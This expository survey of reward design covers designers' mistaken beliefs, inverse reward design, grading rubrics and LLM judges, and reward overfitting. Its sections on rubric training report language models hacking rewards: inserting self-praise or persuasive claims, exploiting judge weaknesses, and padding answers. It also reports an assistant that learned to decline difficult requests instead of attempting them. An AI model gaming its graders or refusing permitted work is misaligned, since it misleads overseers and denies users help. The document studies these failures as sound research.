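A reward can also fail because the designer is wrong about what the agent can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has confused them and so rewards the switch that leads to the unsafe state. To the designer, this reward looks correct, and any reward that made the agent press the safe switch would look wrong.

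Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward to recover, and they present this as an objection to inverse reward design. The designer's expectation, to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, stays the same however the switches work. But the example depends on rewarding the pressing of a switch. If the designer could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work with either arrangement. This is another reason to reward outcomes where possible, though doing so doesn't help when a false belief makes the designer leave out an outcome.

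Their method is meant to recover the designer's expectations by taking a model of the world as the designer imagines it and finding every optimal plan under the written reward. A state that all these plans visit may be a goal, while a state that none of them visits may be forbidden, or the designer may simply have had no reason to send the agent there.

Suppose the park robot's designer believes that a bridge is open, so every best plan crosses it and none crosses the yard or the flower bed. In fact the bridge is closed. The written reward doesn't show whether the designer wanted the robot to be on the bridge or only to reach the door beyond it, so the program asks. If the designer says that the bridge doesn't matter and the yard is allowed, the robot can cross the yard without the program having to ask about the flower bed.

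On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the method needed between 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. Any plan it finds meets all the expectations, provided that the answers and the model of the designer's beliefs are correct. A modified version of inverse reward design usually violated at least one expectation. This comparison mainly shows that asking questions helps, since the modified version couldn't ask any. It isn't a fair test of the original, because the modified version left out both the probabilities and the cautious planning.

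Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the program already has the designer's beliefs as input, and they simulated the answers. They point to existing methods for learning people's beliefs about an agent. A simpler start would be to ask a lay designer to sketch the route they expect, then compare it with the robot's plan. A difference could reveal the closed bridge before anyone changes the reward.

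### When designers' mistakes follow a pattern

All these methods assume something about how designers go wrong. Inverse reward design assumes that, apart from random errors, designers write rewards that work in their tests. Some evidence suggests that this is close enough to be useful. In the grid study by Ratner and colleagues, applying inverse reward design to rewards that people had written for all the maps at once reduced regret. But those people could check their rewards against a target trajectory.

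The assumption fails for a first draft that nobody has tested. The reward of +1 for each step towards a goal, for example, makes an agent step back and forth. The program would infer that the designer wanted this behaviour, because the reward produces it in the test environment. Suppose the two possible aims are -1 for every step until the goal and +1 for every step forward. Over 200 moves, stepping back and forth earns -200 under the first aim and 100 under the second, so the program would assign almost all the probability to the second, which is wrong. Before inferring anything, it should therefore show the designer the agent's behaviour and let them judge whether it is acceptable.

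Combining several rewards makes a mistake worse if they all share it. Suppose a designer misreads the same slider in five environments, and each resulting reward favours a wrong aim over the right one by 3 to 1. The program treats the five rewards as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, which gives 243 to 1. But all five came from one misunderstanding, so the odds should still be 3 to 1. Lay designers are likely to make such mistakes, because someone who grades situations by how good they look will do so in every environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes independent errors, and left models of systematic bias and studies with people to future work.

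*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) assumes a specific pattern in which people attend to some aims and neglect others. Its program uses demonstrations to identify which aims the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught aims, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then asks preference queries about the neglected aims and tells the person what to look at.

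In simulations with few queries, discarding the doubtful conclusions improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method, which has to use its early queries to undo them. In a user study, this step and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Nobody has shown that the approach works equally well for written rewards, but it suggests that a weight the designer never changed, like the zero for ice, should count as unknown.

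A more realistic model of people doesn't always produce better inferences. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used demonstrations from 60 online participants on a coloured grid. Some participants were only trying to score points, while others were also trying to teach a learner which colours were dangerous. Even with the people who were teaching, a program that assumed everyone was just trying to score did slightly better than one that assumed they were teaching, though the difference could be due to chance. With the people who were only trying to score, the program that assumed teaching did clearly worse. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better yet infer their aims less well.

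*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but only in contrived cases. In its experiments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model more closely matched people's actual behaviour. Both papers study demonstrations, so neither shows how accurately a program must model someone who writes rewards.

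Asking for comparisons doesn't remove the problem either, because people's preferences also depend on what they believe about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a choice between a path that is best for a perfect agent and a safer one that is better for an agent that makes mistakes. In its human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A doctor who overestimates how precisely a program can dose insulin may prefer a risky plan, and the repaired reward will then favour it. Showing the doctor how often the current agent misses its target, before asking for comparisons, could prevent some of these mistakes.

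## Grading guides as rewards for language models

A doctor, lawyer, teacher or product manager can now help write a reward without using a simulator or any code. They write a grading guide, often called a rubric, that lists what a good answer should contain, and a company trains a language model to follow it. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer against the guide, and the marks become the reward.

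People revise a grading guide in much the same cycle as they revise a robot's reward, except that each rollout is a piece of text. The person who wrote the criteria can read and change them directly, which is rarely possible with reward code. But the judge can misread an answer, and the model in training can learn to write answers that the judge misreads.

### From criteria to a score and an update

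In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own grading guide. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, and fewer for other details.

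The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program works out the score:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty. This version of the formula comes from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole guide and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better, but a single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered an answer's score.

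The model in training writes several answers to the same question, and the learning algorithm compares each score with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. Such ties are common when answers can only pass or fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds one time in ten. When it writes eight answers to a question, all eight fail 43% of the time. Scoring answers on several criteria with partial credit makes ties less common.

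A program can check some criteria without a judge. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a model that extracts dates, provinces and other facts from military press releases. An answer in the wrong format scores 0, and any other answer scores the fraction of facts it gets right. An exact comparison can mark a correct answer wrong, because 197 of the 4,822 reference answers spell the province of Paktia as "Paktya". The post suggests combining such checks with a judge, for example by giving the program 30% of the weight and the judge 70%.

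### One guide through two revisions

Suppose a maths teacher writes a guide for feedback on pupils' work. A pupil has turned 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25. The teacher gives 5 points for pointing out the mistake, 3 for a hint about the next step and 2 for encouragement. The model writes three answers:

- **Good:** "Good start. You added 5 on the right, but you need to subtract it from both sides. What does 3x equal now?"
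- **Padded:** The same text, followed by the full solution and two other ways to reach it.
- **Gaming:** "Well done! This feedback pinpoints your exact mistake and gives you a clear hint for the next step."

A lenient judge gives all three answers full marks, although the gaming answer neither identifies the mistake nor gives a hint. The teacher therefore makes the criteria specific. The feedback must now include that the pupil added 5 instead of subtracting it, and that the next step is to subtract 5 from both sides. The gaming answer then earns only the 2 points for encouragement.

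The padded answer still gets full marks, even though it leaves the pupil nothing to do. In a second revision, the teacher adds a 4-point penalty for going beyond the next step. The table shows each score, with $A_i$ in brackets.

| Guide | Good | Padded | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (0) |
| Specific criteria | 1.0 (+0.71) | 1.0 (+0.71) | 0.2 (-1.41) |
| Penalty added | 1.0 (+1.22) | 0.6 (0) | 0.2 (-1.22) |

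The good answer gets full marks from all three versions, so a teacher who tested the guide only on good answers would not have found a problem. The size of the penalty is also a value judgement. With a 4-point penalty, the padded answer still beats one that names the mistake but offers no hint or encouragement, which would score 0.5.

The sign of a weight is also easy to get wrong. A chemistry guide published by Gunjal and colleagues has a criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, with a weight of -1. Taken literally, this deducts a point from answers that avoid the mistake. It did no harm in their training, which didn't use the numerical weights, but a newcomer could easily copy the pattern.

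### What training on guides has gained

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the criteria, and 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The comparison is with a model trained on a judge's overall ratings without a guide. In a separate experiment, they trained on some HealthBench questions and tested on others:

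| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Guide by a language model | 32.0% |
| Guide by people | 34.8% |
| Guide by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

An expert may therefore be able to write good example answers and leave most of the criteria to a model. That would save a lot of work, since the medical training set has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Using the same generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using a separate guide for each.

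GPT-4o-mini scored answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is less open to this objection, but it is much smaller.

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, needed far less from their experts, who graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades, and combined the guide with an automatic measure of search results. The combined reward improved retrieval of relevant documents by up to 6% compared with pass-fail rewards. Scores differed within 44% of the groups of answers, against 6.5% with a pass-fail reward. But the training questions covered general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't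 show how well 100 grades can capture specialist financial judgement.

### How well judges agree with people

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A strong judge can thus be fairly accurate, but it costs much more to run, and training requires a huge number of marks.

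Rezaei and colleagues collected human grades for 1,000 questions and found that judges scored 0.77 on expert questions and 0.81 on everyday ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So judges seem less reliable on the subjects where a company most needs an expert's guide.

A judge's verdict may also depend too little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been unclear, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. A designer can run the same test on a few criteria before trusting a judge with them.

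The wording of criteria affects how well judges agree with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short, concrete examples to expert-written criteria raised agreement by 3-4%, while having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15-20%. This doesn't contradict the good results of model-written guides in training, but it is a reason to compare scores before and after a model rewrites an expert's criteria.

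### Answers that persuade the judge

A language model can gain reward through something close to persuasion, whereas a robot can exploit a bug in its simulator but can't persuade it. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier training in which models began to insert sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and judges often accepted these claims.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking by giving a judge known weaknesses in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained a small model with each feature on two sets of tasks and tracked the scores with and without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

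A bonus for self-praise could do a lot of damage. Training on medical questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. The problem may not show up on a different test, though. After training on instruction-following tasks, the self-praising model scored much lower than the one trained without a bonus on a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers (10.5 against 8.5).

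Models tended to find a weakness in a grading guide sooner when the feature it rewarded already appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers it accompanies. A designer might miss the problem at first because early examples of the feature often appear in answers that deserve their high scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

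The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often. The teacher's revised guide invites the first kind of error, because the criterion "says that the pupil added 5 instead of subtracting it" contains two claims, and a judge may give full credit for "you added 5" alone. Splitting it into two criteria would make partial credit explicit.

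Grading programs are harder to fool with persuasive wording, but models can still exploit them. The blog post on extraction describes an assistant that Shopify trained to write database filters. When asked for customers whose status was "enabled", it learned to search for a customer tag containing that word instead of checking the account status. It also learned to explain why it couldn't help with difficult requests instead of attempting them.

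### When the judge is right but the guide is incomplete

A better judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from the grading guide. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong judge with the original model. When the panel used the guide, it preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of the questions, but without the guide, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored higher than the original's for completeness (+1.07), but lower for accuracy (-0.85), relevance (-1.10) and especially conciseness (-2.91).

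A probable reason is that 90% of the weight in these guides rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. The model could score higher by adding facts, warnings and headings, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. HealthBench, whose criteria came from people, has a similar though smaller imbalance (76% against 23%). So experts probably write lopsided guides too, since it is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it might mislead someone.

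Adding penalties in advance may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that their model-written penalties made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that useful penalties require someone to anticipate how the model will fail. The teacher's penalty was easy to write because the teacher had already seen a padded answer.

A designer can find out which part is at fault by marking a few high-scoring answers by hand, one criterion at a time. If the judge credited a criterion that the designer thinks the answer doesn't meet, either the judge made a mistake or the wording is ambiguous. If the designer agrees with every mark but still dislikes the answer, the guide is missing something. With the first draft of the teacher's guide, this check would find a problem with the judge in the gaming answer and a gap in the guide in the padded answer.

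Software can help people decide when to look. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family mark answers every 20 steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the guide, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the guide. When the weak judge was used for training, this measure stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

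A guide can also be made harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the guide before training begins. Dropping criteria may discourage a model from relying on any one of them, but it can't add a penalty that the guide lacks.

### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues revise the grading guide while the model is being trained. At each step, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and lists differences that the guide doesn't cover. It then turns these differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. By default, it compares eight pairs of answers and adds about eight criteria.

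In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the guide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks until a person or program compares them and identifies the difference. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total weight of the missing criteria limits how far each update can go in the wrong direction.

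They started from guides written by people and tested the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a rival:

| Training | Wins | Wins after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written guides | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written guides with criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The adjustment removes the entire gain from the human-written guides, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to write longer answers. The added criteria produced a small improvement that remains after the adjustment. They also raised accuracy on the hard science questions from 36.2% to 38.1%.

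Nobody approves the new criteria in this method, so it may add requirements that the expert doesn't care about. *RubricCraft* (2026) also uses differences between attempts instead of a person's grades. It would be safer to show the expert each pair of answers with the proposed criterion and let them accept, reword or reject it. An expert couldn't do this at every training step, but could review the most common suggestions between rounds.

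### How grading changes the criteria

People may not know their own criteria until they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine people who built products with language models. Participants used a tool called EvalGen to create automatic checks for a model that had to name and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. A language model suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and then wrote several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, participants marked answers as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

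Seven of the nine participants began with the criteria, and the other two began by grading. Five changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw new kinds of bad answer and reinterpreting old ones. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of them twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

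Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" to describe how people need criteria to grade answers but change those criteria as they grade. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone review at least 20 examples before starting.

Grading also revealed differences in meaning that the wording of the criteria had hidden. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore a brand that appeared only as #Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same program, which searched for the # character and so suited only the participant who wanted Nike listed. On average, participants rated the match between the final checks and their marks 3.8 out of 7.

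The study was small, participants had at most 40 minutes, and nobody trained a model on the results. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting the criteria to the answers they saw. If so, the criteria should change even more during training, where each update changes the model's answers.

Drift isn't always an improvement. Changing "all" to "most" may correct an unrealistic rule, or it may lower the standard to what the model already does. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) examined this question with five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three requests, then saw three answers to each request and revised the criteria or added to them. None of the dietitians or teachers had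 written criteria for a language model before, so they were much like the experts a company might ask to write a guide.

Before seeing any answers, the experts set specific requirements, such as limits on added sugar. Lay users cared more about clear language and layout, and the language models mostly restated the request. Seeing the answers led people to add useful corrections. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. But all three groups also began to ask for features the answers already had. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing the answers, and added an average of 1.4 afterwards.

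Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether people were discovering what they wanted or fitting their criteria to the examples. The study can't settle this, because nobody tested which version of the criteria led to better answers. It does support having experts write a first version before they see any answers and saving that version. If they later relax a requirement, they can check whether they have changed their minds or only got used to the model.

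A designer also needs to see what each change does. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a judge's ratings with their own opinions of a chatbot's answers and found disagreements. But they couldn't see how new wording would change the ratings, and they made only minor edits. A tool could show the effect of each edit by regrading a saved set of answers, including good ones, padded ones and ones that game the guide.

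### Helping people judge long answers

All these checks depend on a person reading answers carefully, which is tiring with long answers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits two competing answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. In a study with 160 online participants, this made people's choices 4.7% more accurate on average, and 6.4% more accurate when they were unsure, but they took 18 seconds longer. Accuracy was measured as agreement with an existing set of human preferences, which may contain mistakes. The researchers say the tool is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, since these belong to the text as a whole.

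A list of claims would make the extra solutions in the padded answer obvious to the teacher. It wouldn't show whether the feedback sounded kind, so the teacher would still have to read the original. Splitting an answer into claims also doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether a claim is true.

Another way to help users is to ask them for small decisions before the model produces anything long. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, do this for people who want a website but can't write a technical specification. The system divides the project into parts and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one. Users can also say they don't care or don't know, and their answers shape later questions. The finished specifications met 9% to 54% more of the user's hidden requirements than those from an ordinary conversation, depending on the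 language model.

Zhou and colleagues also report using user feedback as a reward to train the system to ask better questions. This directly involves non-experts in training a language model, although another language model played the user in most of the experiments. A simulated user has a fixed list of requirements to consult, whereas the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were still working out theirs.

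## When repeated revision converges and when it drifts

As a designer keeps revising a reward, the changes usually get smaller and the complaints rarer. This may be because the reward now captures what the designer wanted, because the designer has run out of tests that it fails, or because the designer has got used to the agent. Revision converges in a useful sense only if the agent does better on the true performance measure, $F$, in situations the designer did not use when revising.

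A reward can improve without approaching any particular formula. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the revised rewards trained better agents but did not move closer to the experts' versions. One reason may be that the first drafts for table-top tasks were already fairly close, at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the simple simulated bodies, one method's rewards did move closer, mainly on two tasks where its first drafts had been little better than random. Perhaps revision moves a reward towards the expert's version only when the first draft is very bad.

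### What convergence depends on

Guarantees of convergence come with conditions. The limit that Shi and Knox give on the number of questions, for instance, holds only if the designer has one fixed set of weights, answers every question accordingly, and has chosen measures that capture the aims. Revision after training also needs test cases that the designer hasn't used for tuning. A different failure follows when each condition is missing:

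| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences | The reward settles on something the designer no longer wants, or never did |
| Sufficient outcome measures | The agent sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out |
| Honest and informative comparisons | The reward fits the cases compared and is arbitrary elsewhere |
| Tests on fresh cases | The reward suits one set of tests or one learning setup |

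If a designer's preferences change partway through the questions, the program that finds the price of ten minutes by halving a range can settle on a price at which the designer never valued them, even though none of the answers conflict. Suppose that after three answers the program has narrowed the price to between $4.14 and $6.68, and the designer then changes jobs and starts to value ten minutes at $8. Every remaining question is about a price below $6.68, so the designer says yes each time, and the program closes in on $6.68.

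Such changes are probably common, since Shankar and colleagues saw people revise their criteria while grading. Repeating an early question would reveal the change, as it would a mistaken answer, and the designer could then say which answer still holds.

People may also answer strategically. A designer who thinks the car uses toll roads too often might understate the value of saving ten minutes to make it use them less. The program treats the answer as accurate, so the car then avoids toll roads too much.

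### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising an incomplete reward can help at first and then do harm. In their model, a person wants more of several things, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the reward includes only some of those things. If the agent's optimisation converges, everything the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could divert resources from it to earn more reward.

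One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers value the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement. These start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each and can't fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
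|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who checks the true value midway sees a clear improvement. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and the last 0.1 points of reward come with a loss of almost 2 points of true value. Here the true value stops falling at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. These require that the neglected things can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere can't make up for the fall.

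They also prove that a person can benefit from such an agent by changing the reward at regular intervals, based on how the agent has divided the resources so far. This is one of the few theoretical arguments for repeated revision. But the person has to see what the reward omits. In the example, they would have to notice that well-being had dropped from 7 to 5 while the reward was rising, and well-being is the hardest of the four to measure.

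### Overfitting to a learning setup

A reward can also fit the designer's learning setup too closely. Booth and colleagues define this kind of overfitting by comparing two rewards. Reward $r_1$ is overfit to a setup $D_1$ if another reward, $r_2$, does worse in $D_1$ but better across a wider range of setups, $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(r_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(r_2)] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(r_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(r_2)]$$

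$F(r)$ is the true performance of an agent trained on reward $r$. A setup here includes the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

They tested for overfitting on Hungry Thirsty, the grid from Singh and colleagues on which a thirsty agent can't eat. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. In this version a run lasts 200 steps, and the true score is again the number of steps without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

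Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, to train ten agents on each of 5,196 such rewards. They ranked the rewards by the agents' total true scores over the whole of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

| Settings compared | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
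| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The correlation between how well rewards did at a discount factor of 0.99 and at 0.8 was 0.07, so the better of two rewards at 0.99 is also better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and -1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, its agents averaged about 94,300 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 12,600 at 0.99.

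Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers used each of four algorithms to train agents on 107 rewards that participants in their user study had written. Across the six pairs of algorithms, the correlations ranged from -0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best of these rewards was the true score, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Random variation probably explains part of the disagreement, because an average over ten agents is noisy and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The scores also cover all of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly scores lower even if it produces a good agent in the end. But the largest differences persisted in repeated tests, so a designer can't assume that the best reward under one setup will be the best under another.

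### Thirty trained designers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do the same task. Participants came from four US research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning. Eighteen were doctoral students or had finished a doctorate, five were master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if their agent ranked in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

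Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. To check the final rewards, the researchers calculated the best behaviour under each one and compared that behaviour's true score with the highest possible. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so most participants submitted a reward that was wrong in at least some layouts.

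Someone could easily miss this failure by chance. The program chose a new layout for each agent, and a third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. A person who trained three agents, the minimum in the study, had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose final reward worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms for another that scored about 1,000.

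The 68% probably overstates how often people overfit in the strict sense. A rejected reward had to win by only 20,000 steps, or 4 steps per 200-step run, and could do so with any of three algorithms. Someone who chose at random among four rewards might often fail this test too. The researchers also ignored each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the test doesn't show that the final reward was better in the setup they chose it for. It does show that after an hour of trial and error, people often ended up with a reward that was less reliable than another they had tried.

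None of the participants were novices, so the percentages don't apply to lay designers. But the main cause of the invalid rewards, the habit of grading each situation by itself, probably does apply, because people without training share it. The remarks of 83% of participants showed this habit, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. Lay designers are also less likely to spot the error in the total.

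How often lay designers would overfit is harder to guess. They would probably use whatever learning setup their software provided, perhaps without knowing that others existed. They couldn't fit a reward to an algorithm they had chosen, but they would still make every revision in response to that one setup.

### A faulty reward, worked through

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. The participant set the reward to 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, -0.35 for thirst alone and -1.0 for both. Each number looks sensible, but Booth and colleagues found that the best behaviour under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

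A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 points per step for ten steps on average, then spends one thirsty step at -1 before it drinks again. On the smaller grid, food and water are three to nine steps apart. On a good trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, eats for about ten steps at 1 point per step, then walks back thirsty at -1 per step.

| Plan | Points | Steps | Points per step |
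|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 10 × 0.3 - 1 = 2 | 11 | 0.18 |
| Food nine steps away | 9 × 0.3 + 10 - 9 = 3.7 | 28 | 0.13 |
| Food three steps away | 3 × 0.3 + 10 - 3 = 7.9 | 16 | 0.49 |

These figures are approximate because they leave out discounting and the single step on which the agent has just eaten but is already thirsty. They also overstate the value of trips to the food, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. Including abandoned trips lowers the average for distant food below zero, but the average for nearby food stays above 0.3. An agent trained with the food nearby would therefore eat, and its designer would have no reason to suspect a flaw in the reward.

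Lowering the 0.3 to 0 probably wouldn't solve the problem. Staying at the water would then earn about -0.09 per step, and trips to distant food, including the abandoned ones, about -0.2, so the penalty for being hungry and thirsty would still keep the agent at the water. Rewarding only the steps without hunger solves the problem, because an agent that never leaves the water then earns nothing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how rewarding an intermediate goal can keep an agent from pursuing the final one. In its main example, a proxy reward gives the agent one-twentieth as much for the intermediate goal as for the final goal. The agent still earns more on average by staying at the intermediate goal, because a long stretch without reward follows the final one. Water is an intermediate goal here because the agent needs it in order to eat, and rewarding the agent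 directly for water can keep it from eating at all.

### Luck in choosing the best reward

Even with a sound test, the reward with the best result usually owes part of its score to luck. Suppose a designer or a program tests 50 rewards whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements have random errors of the same size. The measured results then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured lead over the average reward is 2.25 × 1.41, or about 3.2. Quality and luck contribute equally to the variation, so only half of that lead, about 1.6, reflects better quality.

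| Rewards compared | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that when all the options are equally good, the winner looks better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with 30. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that the choice may still be sensible. In the example with 50 rewards, the winner is still far better than average, but its score is too high.

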